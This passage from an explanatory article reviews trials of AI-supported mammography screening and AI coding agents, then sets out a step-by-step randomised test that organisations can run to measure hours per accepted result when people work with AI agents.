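To check whether those radiologists missed more cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, so the 12% improvement is less certain than the finding that it did no harm.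 *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports that screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, which would have created work for other doctors.

Mammography already had a second human check to remove, which most agent work lacks. An agent writing a market report, for example, usually adds something to check. The AI also did one narrow task on one kind of image. The nearest equivalent in software is Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes, though Meta has no randomised trial to support it. The 44% reduction covers only reading the images, and the screening programme has to pay for the software.

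### A test an organisation can run

An organisation can copy the most useful parts of these trials without a research department. The plan below measures hours per accepted result and works best where people do many similar tasks.

1. List the tasks before anyone knows which will use an agent. Have the author forecast how long each would take by hand.
2. Write down what counts as an acceptable result. The same standard has to apply whoever, or whatever, does the work.
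3. Assign each task at random to an agent or to a person working without one. Keep it in that group in the analysis, even if the author changes course halfway.
4. Log the time of everyone who works on it, including reviewers and any colleagues they ask for help.
5. Record the agents' bill, and the hours spent on training and on maintaining instructions.
6. Follow every accepted result for at least three months. Add any rework to the original task.

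Researchers can use the forecasts from the first step to correct for one group being randomly assigned harder tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, which fell to 19% once the researchers adjusted for the forecasts.

The total needs to include the hours spent on tasks that people abandon. Suppose each group has 50 tasks. The agent group spends 230 hours and produces 45 acceptable results, while the other group spends 250 hours and produces 48. The agent group spends 8% fewer hours in total, but only 2% fewer per acceptable result (5.1 instead of 5.2).

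Quality also needs careful measurement, because some developers in METR's second trial said that the finished code differed depending on whether they had used AI. A reviewer could grade a random sample from both groups without being told which code was written with AI. An agent's style may reveal this anyway, but hiding the label is still better than showing it.

Logging time is hardest for people who run several agents at once, since they can't say which task a given half hour belonged to. They could instead report what they are working on when prompted a few times a day. If a reviewer who works 40 hours a week reports checking agents' work in 10% of their responses, they spend about four hours a week on it. A few weeks of responses from a whole team would give a usable average, though not a reliable figure for each task.

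Some people refuse to work without AI. The organisation can record the tasks they withhold from the test, along with their forecasts, to see what the test is missing. Short test periods may make working without AI easier to accept.

An organisation that hasn't yet given people the tool can randomise when they get it. In San Diego, half the volunteers started receiving drafts three weeks after the others. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that promising everyone eventual access can reduce dropout. Once everybody uses agents all day, it may be more practical to compare two ways of using them, such as with and without a handoff note. This will show whether the note saves time, but not whether agents save time overall.

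A small test can detect only a large effect. With 246 tasks, METR's first trial had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 100 similar tasks, the margin would be about 29 points. The shop's saving of 53 hours in 500 is about 11%, and detecting a saving of that size would take roughly 1,000 tasks.

A test that runs for months also has to allow for changes in the tool. The Wisconsin researchers couldn't control when the vendor updated its scribe and got no notice of updates, so they checked the usage and documentation figures every two weeks and investigated sudden shifts. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes how they also spent time setting up the workflow before the trial began. A company could let people practise for a few weeks before its test and record those hours as set-up time.

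The three-month follow-up is easy to cut short when an early result looks good. People who deal with late mistakes, like the shop's bookkeeper, will need to know that the test is running and where to log their time.
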